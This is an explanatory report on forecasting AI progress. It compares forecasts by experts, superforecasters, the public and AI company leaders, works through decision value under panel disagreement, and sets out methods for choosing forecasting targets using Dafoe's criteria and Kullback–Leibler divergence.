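Experts and superforecasters can also give similar forecasts once they assume the same evidence. In a forecasting exercise by METR (2025), both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the median expert gave 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%.

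### How views moved over nine months

The best evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds comes from the technological Richter scale, because the same people answered that question twice. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average expected level for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose about half as much, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

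The Forecasting Research Institute also looked at which level each person thought most likely. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose a "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards (38%). By the eighth, their most common choice was a "technology of the century", the level of electricity (43%). By then, superforecasters and experts gave nearly identical average probabilities to the level of electricity (34% and 35%) and to that of agriculture (23% and 24%). Experts still gave the highest level a slightly higher probability, 11% compared with 8.5%.

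Superforecasters started lower than experts and so had more room to rise, but the public started lower still and hardly rose. People who follow AI closely may have reacted to the same news in similar ways, while most of the public may not have heard it or been impressed by it. The survey can't separate these explanations. It does avoid a problem with comparing one-off surveys, where part of a shift may come from who happened to answer each time. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 put AGI at 2060, while those surveyed in 2023 put it at 2047.

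### Company leaders

Murphy and colleagues collected public statements by the leaders of four AI companies:

| Leader | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and will almost certainly surpass all humans combined by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things |
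| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | Developers will probably achieve AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI may arrive in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end |

Murphy and colleagues summarise company leaders' dates for human-level or superhuman AI as 2026 to 2029. That excludes Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035. The leaders disagree by years, and averaging their dates would hide this, just as a panel's median can.

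The median expert's dates are much later. The median year for AGI is 2050, but that assumes the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the conditional forecasts by 80% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 40% by 2047. These figures are approximate because medians of different answers don't combine exactly.

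Some of the gap between company leaders' and experts' dates comes from different definitions. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A system that was mediocre at a few occupations could meet that definition but fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test. But Amodei's definition is nearly as demanding as the institute's, so definitions can't explain why his date is so much earlier than the median expert's.

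The claims about jobs are even harder to compare. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August, Musk agreed with a social media user who had written that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert forecast 2% growth in white-collar jobs, which is well below the 6.8% that recent growth would imply but incompatible with Musk's claim. Amodei said only that high unemployment "could" happen and gave no probability, so someone who sees a 10% chance of it could agree with him and still forecast growth in white-collar jobs.

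Altman's remarks about tiny companies show how a change in the target can create an apparent disagreement. He has said that billion-dollar companies with ten people will appear "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen predicted billion-dollar companies run by two or three people in about two and a half years, Altman thought it could happen sooner. LEAP's target requires three companies, each with at most five full-time employees and a value of $10 billion. The median forecaster in all three groups gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027. But these companies would have ten times the value and half the staff of the ten-person companies Altman described. They would be much rarer, and Altman himself might not expect them until 2032.

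LEAP's industry employees gave forecasts similar to those of other experts, so working at an AI company does not by itself seem to produce the leaders' views. Some panelists explained why they distrusted the leaders. One called Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code in the US a "fantastic dud", and another pointed to Musk's years of overpromising about self-driving cars.

### Milestones that the public expects sooner

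The usual order of the groups might seem to reverse when they are asked whether AI will have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked some people how likely such AI was to exist by a given date, and others for the year by which that probability would reach a given level.

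| Median answer | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system already existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The public gave higher probabilities of conscious machines by 2024 and 2034, but a lower one by 2100. Its answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. People asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90% said 2075, while people asked for the probability by 2100 said only 60%. People naming a year could not answer "never", which may have made their answers earlier. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and combined both forms, they found no significant difference between the groups'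 median forecasts. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the public expects conscious machines sooner. It shows more clearly that the public was more inclined to think they will never exist.

The groups may also have looked for different signs of subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think that any of the listed abilities required it. Expecting competent AI therapists soon would therefore give most of the public, but not most researchers, a reason to expect AI with subjective experience soon.

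Dreksler and colleagues knew of no earlier study comparing the public with AI researchers in general on this subject. In previous polls of the public, including the Sentience Institute's AIMS surveys, respondents had expressed a similar mix of doubt about present systems and openness about future ones. But those polls can't show which group expects the milestone sooner, because researchers weren't asked the same questions.

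### Possible reasons for the public's forecasts

Low effort is unlikely to be the main reason the public appears to expect slow AI progress, although careless respondents might stay close to the current figures that LEAP shows them. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group systematically expected more progress. LEAP's public panelists also typically spend much longer on a survey than the 10 to 15 minutes that Pew Research Center aims for in its regular opinion panel. However, someone can be diligent and accurate on other topics and still know little about AI.

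But people willing to do this much forecasting may be unusual in other ways that weighting does not correct. If they also follow technology more closely, the gap between experts and the wider public could be larger than LEAP found. The comparison of accurate and inaccurate forecasters can't rule this out, because everyone in it had volunteered for that kind of work. Dreksler and colleagues used a nationally representative sample and found no significant gap between the two groups' median forecasts, but they asked about consciousness, so neither result is much evidence for or against the other.

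Different definitions matter less here than in the comparison with company leaders, because LEAP's experts and public read the same text. They could still understand it differently. FRI dropped one question about AI use in school lessons because so many people had misread it.

Unfamiliarity with the subject may explain more, though nobody has tested this directly. People who don't know how long drug approval takes have no reason to put their 2027 forecasts near zero, and people who haven't watched benchmark scores climb have no reason to expect a steep rise later. Their forecasts would change little from one date to the next, and would be relatively high for near dates and relatively low for distant ones. The public's forecasts for drugs and for subjective experience both follow this pattern. For the five-person companies, however, the public had the earliest median date, though it was still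 several years away.

### Hopes, fears and policies

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance don't show whether people expect to like the result. Pew has surveyed experts and the public about AI's impact over the next 20 years, but Murphy and colleagues point out that it asked for opinions that no measurable outcome could later prove right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to all three LEAP groups in the spring of 2026. It found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI's overall impact on the US to be positive. These answers can't be scored either, because there is no rule for what would count as positive.

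The gap between experts and the public varied by skill. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 58.3% and 36.9%. But similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

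The public expected AI to have smaller effects than experts did on most measures of progress, though many of its members still expected those effects to be bad. In the ninth wave, the public also considered a major AI-driven harm event less likely, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Its median probability was about half that of the experts and superforecasters.

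Groups with similar forecasts can also prefer different policies. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. Yet the economists preferred targeted measures: 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, while 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported all three policies.

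Dreksler and colleagues found that AI researchers and the public had similar median forecasts for AI with subjective experience, but 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, compared with 17% of researchers. Two thirds of the public also wanted governments to start regulating these systems immediately, while the researchers were almost evenly split.

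## Why a median forecast is not enough

People who commission forecasts usually have a decision to make, but often see only the panel's median or average. That may be enough to decide whether to act today, but it doesn't show whether they should find out more first, or what they would need to find out.

### A decision with a divided panel

Suppose a company can take a precaution that costs 50 and averts a loss of 100. Half of its forecasting panel gives the loss an 80% chance if the company does nothing, and the other half gives it 5%. The company has no reason to trust one half more than the other, so it uses the average, 42.5%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 42.5, less than the 50 for the precaution, so the company should not take the precaution. But nobody on the panel believes 42.5%, and half the panelists think the company is making a serious mistake.

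Now suppose the company could learn which half is right before it decides. If the probability is 80%, it takes the precaution and pays 50. If the probability is 5%, it does nothing and expects to lose 5. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected cost falls from 42.5 to 27.5. The company should be willing to pay up to 15 for this information.

If everyone on the panel had said 42.5%, there would be no better half for the company to identify. Evidence new to the whole panel might still help the company, but the forecasts would not indicate where to look for it.

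The median is also a poor guide here because it is unstable. With 50 panelists on each side, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle answers, which is 42.5%. One more panelist on either side would move the median to 80% or 5%, but would move the mean by less than half a point.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the price of the precaution:

| Cost of precaution | Best choice at 42.5% | Expected cost | Expected cost if the company first learns which half is right | Gain |
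|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Act | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | Act | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | Do nothing | 42.5 | 27.5 | 15 |
| 85 | Do nothing | 42.5 | 42.5 | 0 |

All the panelists would act at a cost of 3, and none would at 85. In both cases the company can ignore their disagreement, though it is as large as before. Learning who is right helps only when the break-even probability (the cost divided by the loss) lies between the two sides' forecasts.

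A forecasting target that resolves early can provide evidence about which half is right. Suppose the panelists who fear the loss give some event next year a 90% chance, and the others give it 20%. If the event happens, the company should raise its estimate of the loss from 42.5% to 66% and take the precaution. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 13%. The target reduces the expected cost to 33.5, a saving of 9 out of the possible 15. If the two halves had instead given the event 90% and 80%, the estimate would be 45% if it happened and 30% if it didn't. The company would do nothing in either case, so the target would be worth nothing to it.

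The target also has to resolve in time. If waiting a year raised the price of the precaution from 50 to 80, the gain would disappear. But when the panel's forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even point and there is time to wait, a well-chosen target is worth paying for.

### Three routes to a growth forecast

To choose such a target, the company has to know what the panelists disagree about. Imagine three economists who forecast annual economic growth:

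| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Bob | 70% | 4% | 2% | 3.4% |
| Carol | 20% | 9% | 2% | 3.4% |

Alice's forecast is one point below Bob's and Carol's. She and Bob disagree about AI, so a target about what AI can do in two years would help settle their disagreement. It would do little to settle Alice's disagreement with Carol, because they expect the same from the technology but disagree about what it would do to the economy. Bob and Carol give the same forecast only because their differences about AI and its economic effects cancel out.

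Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate these two kinds of disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists at companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

The survey used LEAP's three scenarios for the end of 2030, which include these abilities in software and robotics:

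- **Slow:** AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

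A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios don't specify how widely people would use AI. Respondents estimated the probability that an expert panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. They also forecast annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), after inflation, both overall and under each scenario. The table shows the average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

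| Group | Chance of slow / moderate / rapid | Overall, 2025–29 | If slow | If moderate | If rapid | If rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% / 47% / 14% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 38% / 46% / 16% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% / 42% / 13% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 41% / 41% / 18% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

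The economists' and AI specialists' overall forecasts are almost identical, but if AI progresses rapidly, the specialists expect growth by the late 2040s to be almost two percentage points higher than the economists do. Even so, no group's median comes close to the 30% annual growth that some writers consider possible. The economists' forecast of 3.5% is below the US average of 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to slow adoption, citing the decades that electrification took. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

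A median can also leave out a risk that matters more than the central case. Economists' median forecast for the share of US adults in the labour force in 2050 was 58.3%, down from about 62% today. For a scenario of rapid AI progress, their median was 55.0%, and their pooled forecasts gave a 10% chance that the share would fall below about 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. Karger and colleagues conclude that if progress is rapid, policymakers "cannot simply plan for the median outcome".

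### How much of the disagreement is about AI

Karger and colleagues then extended the law of total variance, which separates uncertainty from disagreement, to separate the scenarios as well. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
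| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement makes up only about a sixth of the variance, compared with half in LEAP's first waves. This is unsurprising, since growth depends on recessions, wars and elections, which no economist can be sure of. But 98% of the disagreement is about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Measured as a standard deviation, disagreement about these effects spreads the forecasts by about 0.6 percentage points, and disagreement about the speed of AI progress by less than 0.1.

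The second figure is so small because most of the economists expect rapid AI progress to make little difference to growth by 2030. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. If they all thought rapid AI progress would produce 30% growth, the same change in probability would raise the forecast by almost four points. The decomposition therefore shows that economists' disagreement about AI hardly changes their growth forecasts, given the effects they expect, not that they agree about AI.

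In a shorter version of the survey, included in LEAP's February 2026 wave, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice as high as in the main survey, but the median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

Cunningham (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He was comparing published forecasts by people who often had very different technologies in mind. For example, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming it could profitably take over few tasks in the near term. Other economists have modelled explosive growth, assuming AI can automate both production and research. Karger and colleagues accept that different assumptions about AI explain part of that gap. Both conclusions could be right, since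 Cunningham's is about the extremes of the published literature and theirs is about a panel of economists who all read the same scenarios.

Acemoglu's views fit Cunningham's account fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported in July that recent advances in AI had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. He had signed a statement with Erik Brynjolfsson, who had found many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity puzzling. So evidence about the technology can change the views of at least some economists.

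The method also tends to understate disagreement about AI. Respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half giving it between 17% and 60%. The calculation counts the effect of that disagreement as disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably small, because median growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement about which of them is likelier should spread the forecasts by roughly 0.2 points.

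Each scenario also combines software with robots, so two economists who imagine rapid progress could have different machines in mind. However, their written explanations suggested that most pictured something similar.

The results for 2050 are harder to interpret, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. If another expected AI progress to stall, the decomposition would count their disagreement about AI in the 2040s as disagreement about economics. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050, but no one knows how much of that is disagreement about economics.

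### Targets for each part

Forecasters can take targets for the speed of AI progress from the scenarios. One is the share of day-long freelance software jobs that AI can complete for the price a human professional would charge. METR's time horizon is an existing, related measure. For robots, the survey question was whether a panel would agree at the end of 2030 that a single household robot could do at least four of five chores, such as laundry and cooking basic meals, in more than 99% of attempts. An organiser can resolve targets like these even if hardly any business uses the technology.

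Targets for the economic effects should show what happens once AI has reached a given level. GDP growth is too coarse a measure for this. The median economist's 10% and 90% quantiles for overall growth were 1.0% and 4.0%, a range that contains the median forecast for every scenario. Growth of 2.8% over five years would therefore do little to resolve disagreement about those effects.

Adoption is a more informative forecasting target. For the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the median economist forecast 8.0% under slow progress, 12.9% under moderate progress and 24.2% under rapid progress. If AI progress was moderate but the share was still 8%, that would support the economists who stress adoption delays. Labour productivity is one step closer to economic growth. The median forecasts of its annual growth for 2030 ranged from 2.0% under slow progress to 3.2% under rapid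 progress.

Employment targets need a comparison group. Karger and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to employers' adoption of generative AI. A target that tracked only young people's jobs could therefore resolve in favour of the pessimists for reasons unrelated to AI. A better target would compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not.

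A conditional forecast is also more useful if its condition will probably be met. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, so forecasts that depend on it will probably never be scored. An organiser could instead ask how employment at software firms will change in the two years after AI can reliably complete most day-long programming jobs.

### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

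The company in the worked decision took its panel's 80% and 5% at face value. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not do this with estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Extinction through AI has no comparable past cases and no tested theory, so forecasters have only their own judgment, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

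A good track record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster estimates rare risks well, because standard scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with the log score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

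Those numbers depend on their assumption that the two people forecast different events, so that luck affects each score separately. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. By a similar calculation, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. That is still more than most forecasters ever answer, and rarer events would require more. It would also be unclear whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction.

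Narayanan and Kapoor think the harm comes from the authority people give to numbers. When billions of lives are at stake, a cost-benefit analysis that assumes a 1% risk can justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. At 0.01%, the expected benefit of those measures would be a hundred times smaller, and there is no method for deciding between the two figures. Policymakers also interpret the numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

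The mean and median of such estimates can also lead to different decisions. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.1%, almost all of it from one person. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss is worth taking if we use the mean, but not if we use the median. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. But for someone who trusts all ten forecasters equally, the mean is still the right number for an expected cost, so the main question is whether the tenth forecaster deserves that trust.

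Narayanan and Kapoor object only to forecasts of existential risk and their use in public policy. They support forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects, because these events are neither unique nor very rare, and a forecaster can show skill at predicting them. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it very valuable. Their main worry about such targets is that they can be precise without being useful. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this by exam performance.

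For extinction risk, they recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The precaution that costs 3 in the worked decision is similar, since it is worth taking at both 5% and 80%. But this advice doesn't help with expensive precautions that only one side thinks worthwhile. One reader replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and policies should also do well if the risk is high. Another reader pointed out that a decision-maker needs the probability of disaster without the proposed precaution. People who publish estimates rarely state how much protection they assume, so even a well-founded figure could be the wrong one to use.

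Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for long-run, unique or rare events. She argues that they make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Someone who calls a disaster "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, which is much harder after giving a number. She also argues that probabilities can complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions.

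This kind of accountability works well for the milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. It can't work directly for extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts. But people who give extinction a 10% chance usually also have expectations about AI in the next few years. If sceptics expect something different, the outcomes can be evidence for or against each side. These near-term forecasts would test only part of the argument, because someone could be right about how capable AI becomes and still be wrong about whether people keep control of it.

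## Choosing targets on which the views come apart

To test the two sides of an argument against near-term results, an organiser has to find outcomes they disagree about. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave six criteria for choosing forecasting targets in an appendix to *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). The criteria screen out most bad targets, but his advice to prefer outcomes with a probability near 50% can lead to targets on which both sides make about the same forecast.

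### Dafoe's six criteria

A target should be relevant, meaning that it indicates something important about the economy, security or the technology itself. Dafoe's examples include a capability that would threaten the jobs of a large group of people, and AI that is highly effective at cyber-attacks. Scores on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking competitions, meet this criterion. Metaculus once asked how many language-processing papers researchers would post online by 2030, which is harder to justify. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), complains that few AI questions of this kind bear on anyone's decisions. He suggests asking whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, though he admits that such questions may be harder to forecast and resolve.

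The target should also be an accurate indicator. Let E be the important event, occurring or close to occurring, and let Y mean that the target has been reached. Dafoe wants two conditional probabilities to be close to 1:

P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1

The target gives false alarms if the probability on the left is too low, and misses the event if the one on the right is too low. Suppose E is AI that can do most of a machine-learning engineer's job, and we give it a 20% chance. Y is a score above the human baseline on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. If Y has a 95% chance with E and a 5% chance without it, reaching the target raises our probability of E from 20% to 83%. If the chance without E is instead 30%, perhaps because companies train on similar problems, the same result raises our probability only to 44%.

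AI systems can meet a forecasting target without having the ability it is meant to measure. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high RE-Bench score may therefore overstate how well a system can do real research. Targets can also go unmet when systems do have the ability, as when a video game stays unbeaten for years because nobody with a strong system tries it.

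The third requirement is a clearly specified question. Dafoe cites Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will AI reach human level by 2030?" fails this test, since one of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Even computing power per dollar is ambiguous, because the number of operations depends on their numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index, though this costs more and can bore forecasters.

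Dafoe also wants targets whose near-term outcomes forecasters are uncertain about. If they give every target less than a 1% chance, they will learn little when none of them happens. He says that the closer the probabilities are to 50%, the more forecasters will learn from the results about the world and about forecasting ability.

Near-term targets should be ones on which success is evidence of skill at longer-term forecasting, a property that Dafoe calls "epistemically temporally fractal". Growth in computing power may have this property, because the same causes will probably still matter in ten years, but the month in which a company releases its next model probably doesn't. Sempere doubts that short-term skill carries over reliably, because forecasters can pick up habits, such as predicting no change, that work well for a while and then fail. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening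 each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and a forecaster who said 0.1% every year will then have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. Groups of strong forecasters can also differ. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament did.

Finally, the targets should be informative as a set. If a model scores 60% on FrontierMath, it has also passed 50%, so a second target at 50% adds little. Dafoe recommends covering the different causal routes to the important achievements. For AI, these routes might include better algorithms, more computing power and wider adoption.

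### Disagreement matters more than 50%

The advice about 50% makes sense for learning about the world, since evenly balanced events are the hardest to predict. But if everyone says 50%, everyone gets a log score of −0.69 whatever happens, and the result cannot show who was right. A panel can also average 50% because half its members say 90% and the other half say 10%. In that case, a single result favors one half over the other by 9 to 1.

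To find out how well a target separates two people, we can calculate the expected difference in their log scores. Say one forecaster gives the event a probability p and the other gives it q. Their scores differ by ln(p/q) if it happens, and by ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. If p is the true probability, the expected difference is

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero when the forecasts are equal and positive otherwise.

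Suppose the forecasts are 60% and 10%. If the event happens, that is 6 times as likely under the 60% forecast. If it doesn't, that is 2.25 times as likely under the 10% forecast. When the 60% forecast is right, the divergence is

0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.75 nats.

The expected differences from independent targets can be summed. Evidence that favours one view by 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20 = 3.00 nats, so the organiser needs about four targets like this one. The table gives the number of targets needed for other pairs of forecasts, rounded up.

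| Forecasts | Nats if the first is right | Targets for 20 to 1 | Nats if the second is right | Targets for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.76 | 2 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 60% and 10% | 0.75 | 4 | 0.55 | 6 |
| 40% and 1% | 1.18 | 3 | 0.46 | 7 |
| 5% and 1% | 0.04 | 73 | 0.02 | 122 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.02 | 150 | 0.02 | 150 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | No number is enough | 0 | No number is enough |

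Distinguishing a forecaster at 55% from one at 45% takes twice as many targets as distinguishing 5% from 1%, even though the first pair is about as close to 50% as Dafoe could want. Distinguishing 40% from 1% takes far fewer, although one forecaster considers the event almost impossible. If the event happens, the evidence favors the forecaster at 40% by 40 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favors the other by less than 2 to 1. Dafoe allows for such cases in a footnote, where he says that a "long-shot" target is worthwhile for someone who gives it an intermediate probability, even if everyone else is confident.

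These numbers are averages, and actual results can differ widely from them by chance. With four independent targets at 60% and 10%, even if the 60% forecasts are right, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 is only 48%, and there is an 18% chance that the results will favour the wrong forecaster. Both forecasters may also be wrong. In the long run, the 60% forecaster will get the better score if such events happen more than 31% of the time, and the 10% forecaster will if they happen less often.

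An organiser can't make up for small disagreements just by asking 150 questions. Sempere points out that people on forecasting platforms already spend little time on each question, partly because the pay is poor and some scoring systems reward answering many questions. Competitive scoring also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know.

For targets with a numerical answer, collecting quantiles is better than asking whether the result will pass a threshold. Suppose two people forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. They expect scores of 168 and 175, and both have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 6. The divergence is the squared gap between their means divided by twice the variance, or 49/72 = 0.68 nats. If the organiser asks only whether the index will reach 171.5, the divergence falls to 0.42. At a threshold of 185,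 which neither person expects the index to reach, it is only 0.10.

### When targets move together

Two targets can appear to show separate disagreements when there is only one. Suppose Ann gives AI a 60% chance of passing a hard coding test next year, and Ben gives it 10%. Both think an AI that passes has a 90% chance of also passing a mathematics test, and that one that fails has a 20% chance. Ann's overall forecast for the mathematics test is therefore 62%, and Ben's is 27%. This gap comes entirely from their disagreement about the coding test. Once they know the coding result, they agree about mathematics, so the mathematics test doesn't reveal a second disagreement.

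Correlations are usually weaker than this, but they still reduce the evidence. If n targets all have the same correlation ρ with one another, and the forecasters differ equally on each, the targets are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula is exact for bell-shaped forecasts with equal spreads and a rough guide for others. At a correlation of 0.1, an organiser needs six targets to equal four independent ones. At 0.2, the number is sixteen. At 0.25, no number is enough, because the total approaches four without reaching it.

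AI benchmarks are correlated in this way. Epoch AI found that scores on mathematics and computer-use benchmarks rise together with scores on coding-heavy ones, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability. A target on business adoption will therefore usually add more to a set of five benchmarks than a sixth benchmark would.

Statisticians in the 1960s studied a similar problem, how to choose experiments that discriminate between rival scientific models. In 1965, William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed running the experiment for which two models' predictions differ most. In *Discrimination Among Mechanistic Models* (1967), George Box and William Hill also took account of the uncertainty in each prediction. For each pair of models, they added the divergence of each model's predicted distribution from the other's and weighted the sum by the two models' current probabilities.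 The experimenter runs the experiment with the highest total across all pairs, updates the probabilities and chooses again.

An organiser can do the same with forecasters in place of models. Adding the divergences in both directions gives 1.30 nats for forecasts of 60% and 10%, and favours targets that will be informative whichever forecaster is right. Choosing again after each round also avoids using next year's questions to test a view that this year's results have almost ruled out.

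### Six kinds of target

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, 2020), experts ranked the quality of performance measures among the most important research topics in AI forecasting. No single measure meets all of Dafoe's criteria.

| Kind of target | What it measures | How soon it resolves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Success on a set of test tasks | Often within weeks of a model's release | Saturation, training aimed at the test, unrealistically tidy tasks |
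| Time horizons | Length of the software tasks that AI can complete | After METR tests a model | Too few long tasks, and no agreed length that matters |
| Company revenue | What customers pay for AI | Every few months | Different accounting rules, growth without better AI |
| Hours of work assisted | How much people use AI at work | After each survey of workers | Hours of use do not show how much AI helped |
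| Research speed-up | How much more researchers achieve with AI | Weeks for a survey, longer for an experiment | Exaggerated self-reports, faster work on unimportant tasks |
| Economic statistics | Output, productivity and jobs in the whole economy | Every quarter or year, often with later revisions | Other causes hide the effect of AI |

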